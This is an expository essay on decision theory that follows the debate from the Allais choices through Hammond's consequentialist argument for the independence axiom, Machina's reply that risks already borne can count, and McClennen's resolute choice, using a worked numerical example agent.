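# Machina and Hammond on dynamic consistency and non-expected utility preferences

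## The Allais choices and Hammond's argument for expected utility, 1953 to 1988

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and in much of philosophy, of how a rational person chooses between risky options. The person assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the largest sum. Independence has been the most disputed of the theory's axioms. Many people violate it in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953, and Allais thought they were right to do so.

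In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences, in every possible sequence of decisions, must satisfy the independence axiom. The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that Hammond had assumed what he needed to prove, because a person with preferences like those Allais described has reason to let risks already borne affect later choices. The debate thus shifted from single choices to plans, and to how a person should choose partway through a plan, after chance has settled some of the risks.

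### Lotteries and independence

A lottery here is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If a lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The theory does not specify the shape of the function u, which may rise steeply up to the first million dollars and then flatten out for a cautious person but not for a gambler. It does require that the utility of each outcome be multiplied by its probability. Moving .01 of probability from $0 to $1M therefore adds the same amount to expected utility whether it raises the chance of the million from .10 to .11 or from .99 to certainty.

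The independence axiom requires that an agent who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a mixture of A with any lottery Q to a mixture of B with Q in the same proportion. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1952 remark that the third prize should have no "contaminating" effect on the ordering of the other two. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent Q on tails and a choice between A and B on heads, and someone asks before the toss which of the two the agent would take. Since the agent gets Q only on tails, it seems that Q should not affect the answer.

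Expected utility implies the independence axiom, because the term for Q is the same in both mixtures and cancels. Conversely, complete, transitive and continuous preferences that satisfy independence have an expected utility form. The preferences in dispute are complete and transitive but violate independence, and economists call them non-expected utility preferences.

### The Allais choices

Allais's problem has two parts. In one, the agent chooses between

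- a₁: $1M for sure
- a₂: a .10 chance of $5M, a .89 chance of $1M and a .01 chance of $0

and in the other between

- a₃: a .10 chance of $5M, otherwise $0
- a₄: a .11 chance of $1M, otherwise $0.

The most common pattern is a₁ over a₂ and a₃ over a₄. No utility function fits it. Preferring a₁ to a₂ means that

u($1M) > .10u($5M) + .89u($1M) + .01u($0).

Take .89u($1M) from each side and add .89u($0), and the inequality becomes

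.11u($1M) + .89u($0) > .10u($5M) + .90u($0),

which is a preference for a₄ over a₃.

Splitting the lotteries into two stages shows how the Allais choices conflict with independence. Let A be $1M for sure, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of $0.

| Lottery | With probability .11 | With probability .89 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A | $1M |
| a₂ | B | $1M |
| a₃ | B | $0 |
| a₄ | A | $0 |

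Each pair offers a choice between A and B, and the prize in the last column is the same whichever the agent picks. Only that prize differs between the pairs, so an agent who satisfies independence picks A both times or B both times. As Lotito points out, rewriting the lotteries this way also assumes reduction, which means that the agent values a two-stage lottery only by the overall probabilities it yields. For example, the agent treats a .11 chance of a 10/11 chance of $5M as a .10 chance of $5M.

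Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, also reported preferences that broke the axiom at first, but on reflection called them an error. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, repeats the comparison Savage used. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference looks trifling, then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. The two sides disagree about whether the .89 chance of $1M in the Allais choices is like the car, a background item that should be ignored.

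### An agent with numbers

It is easier to follow the dispute with one fully specified agent. Let the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M be 0, 1 and 2. The agent does not multiply utilities by probabilities. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and, for each step up, adds the gain in utility times the square of the chance of getting at least that far. Both steps here are worth 1, so the value of a lottery is

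(chance of at least $1M)² + (chance of $5M)².

Squaring leaves certainty at 1 and shrinks every smaller chance, so the agent values highly the last hundredth of probability, from 0.99 to 1. Such rules are called rank-dependent because the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks against the others. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that agents of this general kind are rational, and calls her theory risk-weighted expected utility.

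| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1² + 0² | 1 |
| a₂ | .99² + .10² | .9901 |
| a₃ | .10² + .10² | .02 |
| a₄ | .11² + 0² | .0121 |

So the agent makes the Allais choices. Its preferences are complete and transitive because every lottery has a numerical value, and they violate only independence. On its own, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so the agent chooses B when offered just these two. Yet it prefers a₁, which contains A, to a₂, which contains B.

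### Raiffa's urn

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the Allais problem into a sequence of events. In Lotito's description, an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 the agent has to announce whether it will take A or B if it draws a white ball. It draws a ball at 9.00 and receives the prize Q if the ball is orange. If the ball is white, the agent chooses between A and B at 9.05.

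Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what Q was, and whether the announcement at 8.55 should differ from the choice at 9.05. Announcing A amounts to choosing a₁ if Q = $1M and a₄ if Q = $0, while announcing B amounts to choosing a₂ if Q = $1M and a₃ if Q = $0. Answering no to both questions therefore rules out the Allais choices.

When the squaring agent faces the urn with Q = $1M, it compares 1 with .9901 at 8.55 and announces A. If a white ball is drawn and the agent then evaluates A and B as though they had just been offered, it compares 1 with 1.65 and takes B. It has learned nothing it had not allowed for, since the announcement was about what to take if the ball was white. With Q = $0, the agent announces B and takes B. An agent who makes the Allais choices but prefers A to B when they are offered on their own would reverse when Q = $0 and not when Q =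 $1M. Anyone who makes the Allais choices and evaluates the options afresh at 9.05 must therefore reverse in one version or the other.

Raiffa's problem is a small decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. An agent is dynamically consistent in a tree if, at every later node, it follows the plan it judged best at the start. The squaring agent is dynamically inconsistent in Raiffa's tree when it chooses afresh at later nodes.

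### Naive and sophisticated choice

Economists had already studied this kind of reversal in choices without risk. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to pleasures that are further off. The consumer may give more weight to champagne on the 26th of next September as the date approaches, only because it is closer. Because the weights depend on how far away each date is, the consumer will generally abandon today's best plan later, even if everything turns out as expected. The exception is a consumer who discounts at a constant rate, for whom the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

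A consumer who does not notice the problem becomes what Strotz calls a "spendthrift". One who does notice can commit to a plan in advance, or can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. In 1976 Hammond extended the analysis beyond consumption. Naive choice means picking the plan that looks best now without asking whether one will carry it out. Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and picking the best plan that one will carry out.

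Hammond illustrates this with a potential addict, an example he uses again in *Rationality in Economics*. A person can decline a drug or start taking it, and after starting can either stop in time or carry on. At the outset, the person ranks stopping in time first, never starting second and addiction last. After starting, though, they prefer to carry on. A naive person starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated person foresees that they would not stop, so they decline the drug. Both would have chosen to start and then stop in time if they could have settled the matter with a single decision at the outset, but neither gets that outcome. In his abstract of the 1976 paper, which appears in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, Hammond adds that under special assumptions naive and sophisticated choice correspond to a preference relation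 only when they coincide.

Hammond then builds the same trap for agents who violate independence, by adding one more option before the draw. Suppose the squaring agent, facing the urn with Q = $1M, can instead take a sure sum a little under $1M whose utility is .995. The plan "draw, and take A if the ball is white" is worth 1, so a naive agent turns the money down. But after a white ball it takes B, so it has given up .995 for the lottery a₂, which it valued at .9901 at the start. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the money. Only an agent that can commit to A in advance gets the best result, 1.

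This argument appeals to bad results, and the naive agent does suffer a loss. But the argument depends on the agent coming to prefer B at 9.05. In the addict's case, a drug explains the change in preference, whereas here the only explanation is the assumption that the agent evaluates A and B as a new problem, which Machina would reject.

### Hammond's premises

Hammond's 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, starts from a rule of behaviour and asks, without relying on losses, what the rule must look like if only consequences matter. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the theory compactly. The rule, written β, assigns a non-empty set β(T, n) of acceptable moves to every decision node n of every tree T. Hammond does not assume preferences at this stage but aims to derive them at the end.

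The domain of trees is unrestricted, so β must be defined for every finite tree that can be built from the given consequences, however artificial. The reason is that a complete theory should cover hypothetical problems as well as likely ones. This demand is strong, and the proof uses it freely, since each step involves constructing a suitable tree and working out what the agent does there.

Next comes the subtree premise. Cut a tree just before some node n, and what remains is a smaller tree T(n) that starts at n. Behaviour at any node n′ of the smaller tree must be the same as behaviour at that node in the whole:

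β(T(n), n′) = β(T, n′).

Hammond calls this premise dynamic consistency, though he concedes that others use the phrase differently, and Machina calls much the same condition consequentialism. Separability is a less confusing name for the premise that, at any node, the agent chooses as if the remaining tree were a new problem with no past.

Consequentialism in Hammond's sense applies to whole trees. Every strategy in a tree yields an overall lottery, and the set of these lotteries is the tree's feasible set. If two trees have the same feasible set, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both. A single choice function C therefore takes any feasible set F to the acceptable lotteries C(F), whatever tree they come in. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who would later divide this principle into parts, quotes Hammond's statement that the tree's structure "must be irrelevant to the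 consequences of acceptable or recommended behavior" (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990).

Last, every branch at a chance node must have a probability above zero.

### From one tree to independence

Raiffa's tree is enough to prove the main result. Let A, B and Q now be any lotteries and let p be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. With probability p the agent reaches node n and picks A or B; otherwise it gets Q. By definition, the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if the first is acceptable when only those two are available.

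1. The subtree that starts at n has the feasible set {A, B}. By consequentialism, taking A is acceptable there exactly when the agent weakly prefers A to B.
2. By separability, taking A is acceptable at n in the whole tree exactly when it is acceptable in the subtree.
3. The agent has no other decision to make, so the mixture of A and Q is an acceptable result of the whole tree exactly when taking A is acceptable at n.
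4. The feasible set of the whole tree contains just two lotteries, the mixture of A with Q and the mixture of B with Q. By consequentialism again, the mixture with A is acceptable exactly when the agent weakly prefers it to the mixture with B.

Together, these steps imply independence: for any Q and any p, the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when it weakly prefers the mixture of A with Q to the mixture of B with Q.

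The squaring agent cannot satisfy all four steps. With Q = $1M it takes B in the subtree, so separability requires it to take B in the whole tree, which gives it a₂. But in a single choice between a₁ and a₂, it takes a₁. If it chooses naively, it satisfies separability but violates consequentialism, because it gets a₁ when it decides once and a₂ when it decides after the draw, even though the feasible set is the same. It can satisfy consequentialism by sticking to A after the white ball is drawn, but that violates separability.

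The ban on zero probabilities is needed because at p = 0 both mixtures equal Q. The agent weakly prefers Q to itself, so the equivalence would make it weakly prefer every A to every B, and therefore be indifferent between all lotteries. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond considers the ban excusable for a single decision maker, who can prune impossible branches without loss, but a real handicap in game theory, where players have to ask what would happen after a move that nobody is expected to make.

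### The ordering, and what continuity adds

Independence is a condition on preferences, so the argument must also show that weak preference is an ordering, meaning that it is complete and transitive. It is complete because β always allows some move, so at least one of any two lotteries must be acceptable.

To derive transitivity, Hammond uses a tree with two decision nodes. Let F be any finite set of lotteries that includes X and Y. At the first node, the agent can take any lottery in F except X and Y, or go on to the second node and choose between those two. If X is acceptable from F, then going on must be acceptable, and so must taking X at the second node, so the agent weakly prefers X to Y. If Y is also acceptable from that pair, the agent may go on and then take Y, so Y is acceptable from F as well.

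Now suppose the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and is offered all three. At least one option must be acceptable. If Z is acceptable, then by the result just given so is Y, and if Y is acceptable, so is X. X is therefore acceptable in every case, so the agent weakly prefers X to Z.

Conversely, any ordering that satisfies independence generates behaviour that meets all the premises, so they require nothing more. They put no limit on what the agent wants, and Hammond grants that someone who maximises such an ordering still meets them even if the ordering is thoroughly unreasonable.

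The premises also fall slightly short of implying expected utility. Consider an agent who always takes the lottery with the higher chance of $5M, however small the difference, and looks at the chance of $1M only to break ties. These preferences satisfy independence, but no utility function represents them, because no gain in the chance of $1M makes up for any loss in the chance of $5M. Hammond excludes such cases by adding a continuity premise. If the probabilities in a tree shift gradually towards some positive limit while everything else stays the same, a move that is acceptable throughout the shift must still be acceptable at the limit. This makes the ordering continuous, and a 1953 theorem of Herstein and Milnor then implies that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Continuity is not at issue in the dispute over Allais, since the squaring agent's preferences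 are continuous.

### Why the subtree premise carries the weight

Hammond's premises concern only behaviour, not plans, so his argument does not rely on any embarrassment in announcing A and then taking B. He observes that even the naive addict satisfies the subtree premise, since the addict does the same thing at the second node whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the part that remains.

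Hammond calls the premise "almost tautological". An agent at node n faces only the tree that starts at n, so what the rule prescribed earlier for that node does not bind the agent unless the rule prescribes it again now. If behaviour at a node is defined as behaviour in the subtree that begins there, the premise is true by definition. In the 2022 restatement, Hammond describes actual behaviour as dynamically consistent "by construction", however inconsistent the agent's plans are.

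The substantive assumption enters at step 1 of the derivation, which applies to T(n) the same choice function that governs an agent who has just arrived and been offered A or B. The squaring agent who has drawn a white ball must therefore choose as if it had never faced the .89 chance of $1M. If T(n) meant only "the rest of the tree, for someone who has come this far", nobody would object to the premise, but nothing would follow from it. The justification for step 1 is that outcomes that can no longer happen should not count. This is plausible, but it is very close to the intuition behind independence, and a person who makes the Allais choices does not share that intuition.

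Hammond allows the past to matter, but only as part of the consequences. If an earlier resolution matters at n, he writes, then the description of the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent honours it. A risk that the agent has run could be treated the same way. The end point of the branch would then be "$1M, after a .89 chance of another prize that did not come up" instead of "$1M", and an agent could prefer that to B while preferring B to a plain $1M. The premises would all still hold, but they would no longer imply that choosing a₁ and a₃ is irrational, because independence would apply to these longer descriptions and not to sums of money.

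## Machina's reply of 1989: risks already borne still count

Machina treats outcomes as plain sums of money and lets the agent's preferences depend on history. He accepts that behaviour over time is a fair test of a theory of choice. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, quotes his remark that economists are "responsible for the logical implications of their behavioral models". But Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that agents with non-expected utility preferences can pass this test, and that the charge of inconsistency depends on a premise its supporters usually leave implicit.

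### The premise behind the charge

When Q = $1M in Raiffa's urn problem, the squaring agent announces A, and its critics predict that it will take B after a white ball. They reach this prediction by cutting off the branch with the orange balls and applying the agent's original preferences to what remains, as if that were a complete problem. Lotito explains that this step assumes separability and that the inconsistency follows from it.

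Without separability, nothing follows about the choice at 9.05. The agent's preferences rank whole lotteries as seen before the draw, and at 9.05, A and B are only the last parts of two such lotteries.

Machina connects the premise to the independence axiom by splitting the axiom into two properties. Replacement separability means that an agent who would swap one prize for another in one lottery would make the same swap, at the same probability, in any other lottery. Mixture separability means that the agent would make the swap exactly when it prefers the new prize in a direct choice. The prizes may themselves be lotteries. The Allais choices violate replacement separability because the agent swaps B for A when the other branch pays $1M but not when it pays $0.

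If an agent carries out its plans and chooses at 9.05 by comparing A and B directly, it must also have planned at 8.55 by comparing them directly, which is what mixture separability requires. The hidden premise is therefore, in Machina's words, "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject", and it can't count against them without independent support. Hammond supported it by arguing that outcomes that can no longer happen should not matter. Machina answers this with a comparison between risk and consumption.

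### Risk as something consumed

Satiation is one of the motives in Machina's examples, which include eating pizza and watching films, as Etchart-Vincent mentions. Suppose someone prefers pizza to salad as the only meal of the day but plans to have pizza for lunch and salad for dinner. By dinner time, lunch can no longer be changed, but nobody expects this person to choose dinner as though they had skipped lunch, or calls them inconsistent for ordering the salad. An observer who predicted a second pizza would have wrongly assumed that the person's preferences were separable across meals.

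Machina treats risk in the same way. A borne risk is one that the agent has faced but that did not come about. He describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", as opposed to being irrelevant. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes this phrase from an earlier version of his article.

The analogy shows that an agent can sensibly let the past affect a choice about the future. It is weaker as a defence of the Allais choices, because eating lunch makes a person less hungry, whereas not drawing an orange ball changes nothing about the agent except perhaps how they feel.

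### The rule for choosing at a node

Let V be the function that gives each lottery its value; for the squaring agent, V is the squaring rule. After a white ball, a separable agent compares V(A) with V(B). Machina's agent instead compares

V(Q, .89; A, .11) with V(Q, .89; B, .11).

The .89 chance of Q stays in the formula even though the agent now knows it will not get Q. In Lotito's equivalent version, the agent at the node ranks the options still available using a conditional preference function, V_Q(Z) = V(Q, .89; Z, .11).

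With Q = $1M, choosing A is worth 1 and choosing B is worth .9901, so the agent keeps to A. With Q = $0, A is worth .0121 and B is worth .02, so the agent takes B. Its choice after a white ball therefore depends on Q but always matches its announcement. The agent also avoids the trap with the sure sum worth .995. It turns down the sum, draws, and takes A if the ball is white, so it gets a lottery worth 1 without having to commit in advance.

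The rule gives dynamic consistency in every tree. Suppose that the agent starts with the best plan and reaches a node n that it had probability p of reaching. Let Z be the lottery that the plan yields from n onwards, and let H stand for everything the plan yields on the branches that miss n, with their probabilities. If the agent now preferred some other continuation Z′, then

V(H; Z′, p) > V(H; Z, p).

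But these are the values, at the start, of two complete plans that differ only from n onwards. The plan with Z′ was available then and would have had the higher value, so the plan with Z could not have been the best. The agent therefore never has a reason to depart from its plan.

The rule does not demand willpower, as Etchart-Vincent stresses. At 9.05 the agent prefers A to B. McClennen's resolute chooser differs in keeping to a plan because it was adopted, although Lotito regards the two approaches as substantially equivalent.

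### Four types of agent

Machina distinguishes four types of agent by how they behave in decision trees. The first maximises expected utility. The other three have non-expected utility preferences. Of these, one is separable and naive, one counts risks already borne, and one is sophisticated. The table shows what each does in the urn problem. The expected utility agent has the same utilities as the squaring agent.

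| Agent | Q = $1M | Q = $0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | plans B, takes B | plans B, takes B |
| Separable and naive | plans A, takes B | plans B, takes B |
| Counts borne risk | plans A, takes A | plans B, takes B |
| Sophisticated | plans B, takes B | plans B, takes B |

The sophisticated agent acts exactly like the expected utility agent here. It foresees that it would take B after a white ball, so it drops the plan with A and chooses a₂, although it prefers a₁. Lotito points out that this agent still makes the Allais choices when it faces them as single decisions. Only the agent that counts borne risk both violates independence and gets the lottery it likes best in each tree.

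### The mother and the coin

Machina's best-known example concerns a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This preference violates independence. If she is indifferent between "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", she should still be indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "Benjamin gets it". The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second is giving Benjamin the treat outright.

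The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then asks for another toss. He can argue that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat before, and that she faces the same choice now. A mother with separable preferences would have to agree, and agree again after the next toss, so she would never hand over the treat. The mother in the story refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

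Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, calculate the effect of a second toss in a case of this kind. If the mother tosses again whenever Benjamin loses the first time, his overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail's is ¼. A mother who wants equal chances therefore has a reason to stop after one toss, but she can see it only if she takes the first toss into account. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the winner owns the prize once the coin has landed and the loser has no further claim to it.

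### Putting the fair chance into the outcome

An expected utility theorist can accept everything the mother does by treating "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because her mother picked her" as different outcomes, the first of which the mother prefers. The same goes for Benjamin. Either result of the toss is then better than either result of picking a child herself, so the toss has higher expected utility and independence holds. She can also refuse a second toss without violating separability, because giving Abigail the treat now completes a fair procedure and tossing again would spoil it.

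Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or give up the axiom. They note that redescription satisfies separability formally, though perhaps not in spirit, since the consequence now includes what happened earlier.

On Machina's view, redescribing outcomes is a problem because it can make any pattern of choice consistent with independence. We could say that someone who takes a₂ and wins nothing receives "$0 after passing up a sure million", which is worse than the plain $0 in a₃. The Allais choices would then satisfy independence. If every outcome's description includes its whole history, no outcome appears in two different trees. A inside a mixture with Q is then a different lottery from A alone, so independence, which compares the two, never applies.

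A defender of independence can reply that outcomes should be distinguished only by differences a person could reasonably care about. This restriction is sensible, and it allows outcomes to be distinguished by whether the mother held a fair toss. It also removes much of the disagreement about her case, since it makes little practical difference whether the history appears in V or in the outcomes. But independence alone can't determine which differences are reasonable to care about, so the two sides still have to argue over whether a lost .89 chance of $1M is one of them.

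### How much history the agent must keep

Machina's rule depends on both the prizes that the agent failed to win and the choices it would have made on the branches it missed, since those choices are also part of H. The economist Peter Wakker focused on the relevance of such counterfactual decisions in a 1996 paper that, according to Etchart-Vincent, improved on Machina's method.

The squaring agent shows how odd this can be. Let G be a gamble that pays $5M with probability .707 and $0 otherwise. Its value is 2 × .707², or 1, so the agent is indifferent between G and $1M for sure. Now someone tosses a coin and offers the agent a choice between G and the sure $1M, whichever way the coin lands.

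| Plan | Chance of at least $1M | Chance of $5M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M after heads and after tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G after heads and after tails | .707 | .707 | 1 |
| $1M after one, G after the other | .854 | .354 | .85 |

Suppose the agent plans to take G whether the coin lands heads or tails, and it lands heads. Machina's rule makes the agent refuse the sure $1M, because taking it would complete a plan worth only .85. If the agent had planned to take $1M after tails, the rule would make it refuse G after heads.

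Gul and Lantto object to this behaviour. They accept that borne risk may matter when the agent has lost or gained something by it. But if the risk has left the agent's options as they were, they think a rational agent should choose as it would have chosen at the start. Here the coin has left both $1M and G on offer, and the agent was indifferent between them, so it has nothing to be disappointed or relieved about. It refuses the million only because it dislikes the mixed plan. A defender of Machina can rightly say that the agent had this dislike from the beginning and is simply acting on it, but then the agent's reason can't be a feeling left over from the risk it has run.

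Another difficulty is that the rule gives consistency wherever the tree begins but doesn't specify the right starting point. Suppose the agent tossed a coin the day before it reached the urn. Heads led to the urn with Q = $1M, and tails would have paid $5M. If the tree starts at the urn, A is worth 1 and B is worth .9901, so the agent should take A after a white ball. If it starts at the coin, the plan with A is worth 1² + .5² = 1.25 and the plan with B is worth .995² + .55², or about 1.29, so the agent should take B.

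The comparison with meals offers little help. A lunch loses its influence by the next day, but V contains no dates, so a prize that the agent missed ten years ago would still count with its full probability. The agent also cannot simply start the tree whenever it makes a plan, because if it planned again at 9.05, with the white ball in its hand, it would start a new tree and take B.

Giving up separability also makes planning harder in practice. A separable agent can work backwards through a tree, settling the last decisions first and then treating them as fixed. Etchart-Vincent observes that a non-separable agent loses this method and may have to compare a very large number of complete plans. With ten decision nodes on ten separate branches and two options at each, working backwards takes ten comparisons, whereas there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete plans to rank.

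### Consistency and reasons

The proof that Machina's agent is dynamically consistent uses no facts about V, so it works for the squaring rule, for expected utility and even for a V that rewards lotteries whose probabilities are round numbers. The agent's later preferences agree with its earlier ones because the rule defines them that way. This is enough to rebut the charge that violating independence makes an agent abandon its plans. But even an absurd V passes the test of dynamic consistency, so passing it can't show that a preference is reasonable. The case for letting borne risk count has to come from what the agent cares about.

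The mother has such a case. Bradley and Stefánsson strengthen it with a version in which the fair option does less good in total. A decision maker can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, in which case the winner receives slightly less. After the toss, giving the full good to the first person would still do more good in total. They argue that the decision maker should nevertheless give it to the winner, because having had a chance was itself a benefit to the two people in the draw. In their view, that chance still has value after the coin lands, and ignoring the result would destroy it.

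Gul and Lantto doubt that we can learn much about choice under risk in general from examples like the mother's. They attribute her behaviour to concerns about equity that arise because the prize can't be divided. Those concerns don't arise for the person drawing from Raiffa's urn, because there is nobody else to treat fairly.

Bradley and Stefánsson also think that the Allais choices are different. People usually defend these choices by citing a dislike of risk, or the regret of ending up with nothing after passing up a sure million. An agent holding a white ball can avoid both by taking A, whatever Q was. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that someone with these motives should plan to take A in both versions of the urn, and then do so, while still preferring a₃ to a₄ in a single decision. Such an agent keeps its plans and satisfies separability but gives up reduction, because it values the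 same overall lottery differently when it will learn the colour of the ball before choosing.

The squaring agent does not fit their description, since it prefers B when it compares A and B afresh. But it too needs a reason to take A when Q = $1M and B when Q = $0. Its only argument for A is that taking it completes a lottery that guaranteed it $1M whichever ball it drew. This restates its preference for a₁ over a₂ without supporting it.

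## McClennen, Rabinowicz and the economists' replies in the 1990s

McClennen gave the squaring agent another reason to take A after a white ball, namely that it had decided to. He argued that an agent that can keep to its decisions ends up with more of what it wants than one that reconsiders at every step. He began by examining Hammond's assumptions more closely.

### Hammond's principle in four parts

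In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen argues that Hammond's principle combines conditions that an agent could accept or reject one at a time. Lotito lists four conditions in McClennen's framework:

- Simple reduction: if the agent makes only one choice, at the start, it ranks plans by the lotteries they yield.
- Coincidence: a plan is acceptable in a step-by-step tree exactly when it would be acceptable if the agent could choose the whole plan at once and have a machine carry it out.
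- Dynamic consistency: at each later node, the agent finds acceptable exactly what the plans it accepted at the start prescribe for that node.
- Separability: as before, the agent treats the rest of the tree as a new problem.

Simple reduction and coincidence together amount to reduction, because they imply that a plan's value depends only on its overall lottery, however many choices it involves. McClennen grants in *Rationality conditions on dynamic choice* (1990) that Hammond understands dynamic consistency somewhat differently, so the conditions match Hammond's premises only roughly.

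The squaring agent cannot meet all four conditions at the urn when Q = $1M. Separability and dynamic consistency together require it to choose the plan with B, while coincidence and simple reduction together require it to choose the plan with A. The table shows which condition each type of agent gives up and what each does when it can take a sure sum worth .995 instead of drawing from the urn.

| Agent | Gives up | Behaviour | Value at the start of what it gets |
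|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | dynamic consistency | draws, plans A, takes B | .9901 |
| Sophisticated | coincidence, and so reduction | takes the sure sum | .995 |
| Resolute | separability | draws, takes A | 1 |
| Machina's | separability | draws, takes A | 1 |

Logic alone does not settle which condition to reject. In *Conclusions* (1990), McClennen points out that anyone who finds the Allais choices reasonable can reject independence, and with it one of the premises used to derive it. Even someone who wants to keep separability can do this by counting fewer plans as feasible and restricting coincidence accordingly, so that independence no longer follows.

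The philosopher Isaac Levi also questioned whether Hammond was entitled to treat one-shot and step-by-step problems alike. In *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, an essay first published in 1991, Levi (2012) considers an agent with two options, each of which leads to a further choice between two more. At the first stage the agent has only two options, because it has yet to make the later choice. It can value acts purely by their consequences and still deny that it is now choosing among four complete plans. Hammond described valuing acts by their consequences as almost unquestioned, but his argument also needs the assumption that the agent is choosing among complete plans, which many people question.

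### Paying to be bound

McClennen objects that the sophisticated agent ends up poorer in every possible case than it would under another plan in the same tree. The agent accepts the sure sum because it expects to take B if it draws. If it drew and took A instead, it would have $1M whichever ball came up.

We can also think of the sure sum as $1M minus a fee. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen imagines an entrepreneur who offers to act for the sophisticated agent for a modest fee. The entrepreneur would draw the ball from the urn, take A if it was white and hand over the $1M minus the fee. The agent will pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than .0099, although it could do the same thing itself for free.

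The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, observes that a sophisticated agent who violates independence will also sometimes pay to have fewer options later and sometimes avoid information. The squaring agent does both. If it has to choose between A and B before it sees the ball, it chooses A and has a lottery worth 1. If it sees the ball first, it will take B when the ball is white, so the draw is worth only .9901, and it therefore prefers to choose without seeing the ball.

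If the agent accepts the sure sum and then learns the colour of the ball, it is also certain to feel regret, at least for a while. If the ball is orange, the agent could have had $1M. If the ball is white, the agent could have had B, which it now values at 1.65. Either way, the agent wishes it had drawn. Rabinowicz, who discusses a similar example by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, finds this embarrassing but thinks the agent can perhaps tolerate it, because the regret need not last. If the ball is white, the agent would have taken B, which might have paid nothing.

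The sophisticated agent's main defence is that "draw and take A" was never a feasible plan, because the agent would have taken B after drawing. An agent has no reason to regret passing up a plan it would not have carried out. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra based a model on this idea, treating the decision maker as a collection of agents, one at each node, who play a game with one another. According to Lotito, they consider it self-deception to adopt a plan while knowing that one will later prefer to abandon it.

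Seidenfeld's central objection was that swapping an option in a plan for another that the agent values equally should not affect whether the plan is acceptable, but for the sophisticated squaring agent it does. On its own, B is worth as much to the agent as a sure sum with a utility of 1.653. If that sum replaces B at the white-ball node, drawing is worth 1 + .653 × .11², or 1.0079, so the agent now turns down the .995.

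Rabinowicz replies, as McClennen had, that this requirement is so close to independence that people who doubt one can equally doubt the other. Seidenfeld tried to derive the requirement from what a sophisticated agent seems to accept, namely that it ranks feasible plans by a single preference ordering and works backwards to find out which plans are feasible. Rabinowicz answers that the proof depends on nodes where several moves are equally good, so working backwards doesn't tell the agent which move it will make. The agent could analyse the tree separately for each tied move, treat the tied moves as equally likely, or adopt a looser standard of feasibility. Rabinowicz argues that the first two options make the proof invalid, while the third leaves an agent who violates independence with no reason to follow a single ordering.

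### Resolute choice

McClennen thinks that the agent can carry out the plan. A resolute agent ranks the plans at the start, adopts the best one and treats that ranking as "dispositive of evaluation in the future", a phrase Lotito quotes. After a white ball it takes A, so it gets its $1M and pays no fee. It would take B if someone offered it just those two lotteries with no earlier plan.

Machina's agent makes the same moves at the urn, but its formula for comparing A with B has no term for what the agent decided. If the agent forgot its plan and was holding a white ball, it could still work out from the decision tree that it should take A. For McClennen, the plan the agent adopted governs the later choice, though he also considers letting an agent follow what it would have resolved if it had thought about the matter.

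The difference is clearer in Hammond's example of the addictive drug, which involves no chance events and so no borne risk. A resolute person starts taking the drug and then stops in time because they had decided to, even though by then they would prefer to continue. Machina's rule does not help here because it specifies how an agent applies its original preferences partway through a tree, and the drug changes the preferences themselves.

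Critics object that the agent prefers B at 9.05, so being resolute means acting against its present preference. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen describes the critics' view that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so anyone who tries to be resolute will end up behaving like a naive agent. If the critics are right, the sophisticated agent has done as well as it could.

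McClennen answers that this objection presupposes separability. If a past decision counts only when the agent would make the same choice afresh, then committing to a plan means nothing. Whether rational agents treat past decisions this way is the point in dispute. He believes rational people can coordinate with their future selves by following plans they have deliberately adopted, and the entrepreneur's fee gives them a reason to do so.

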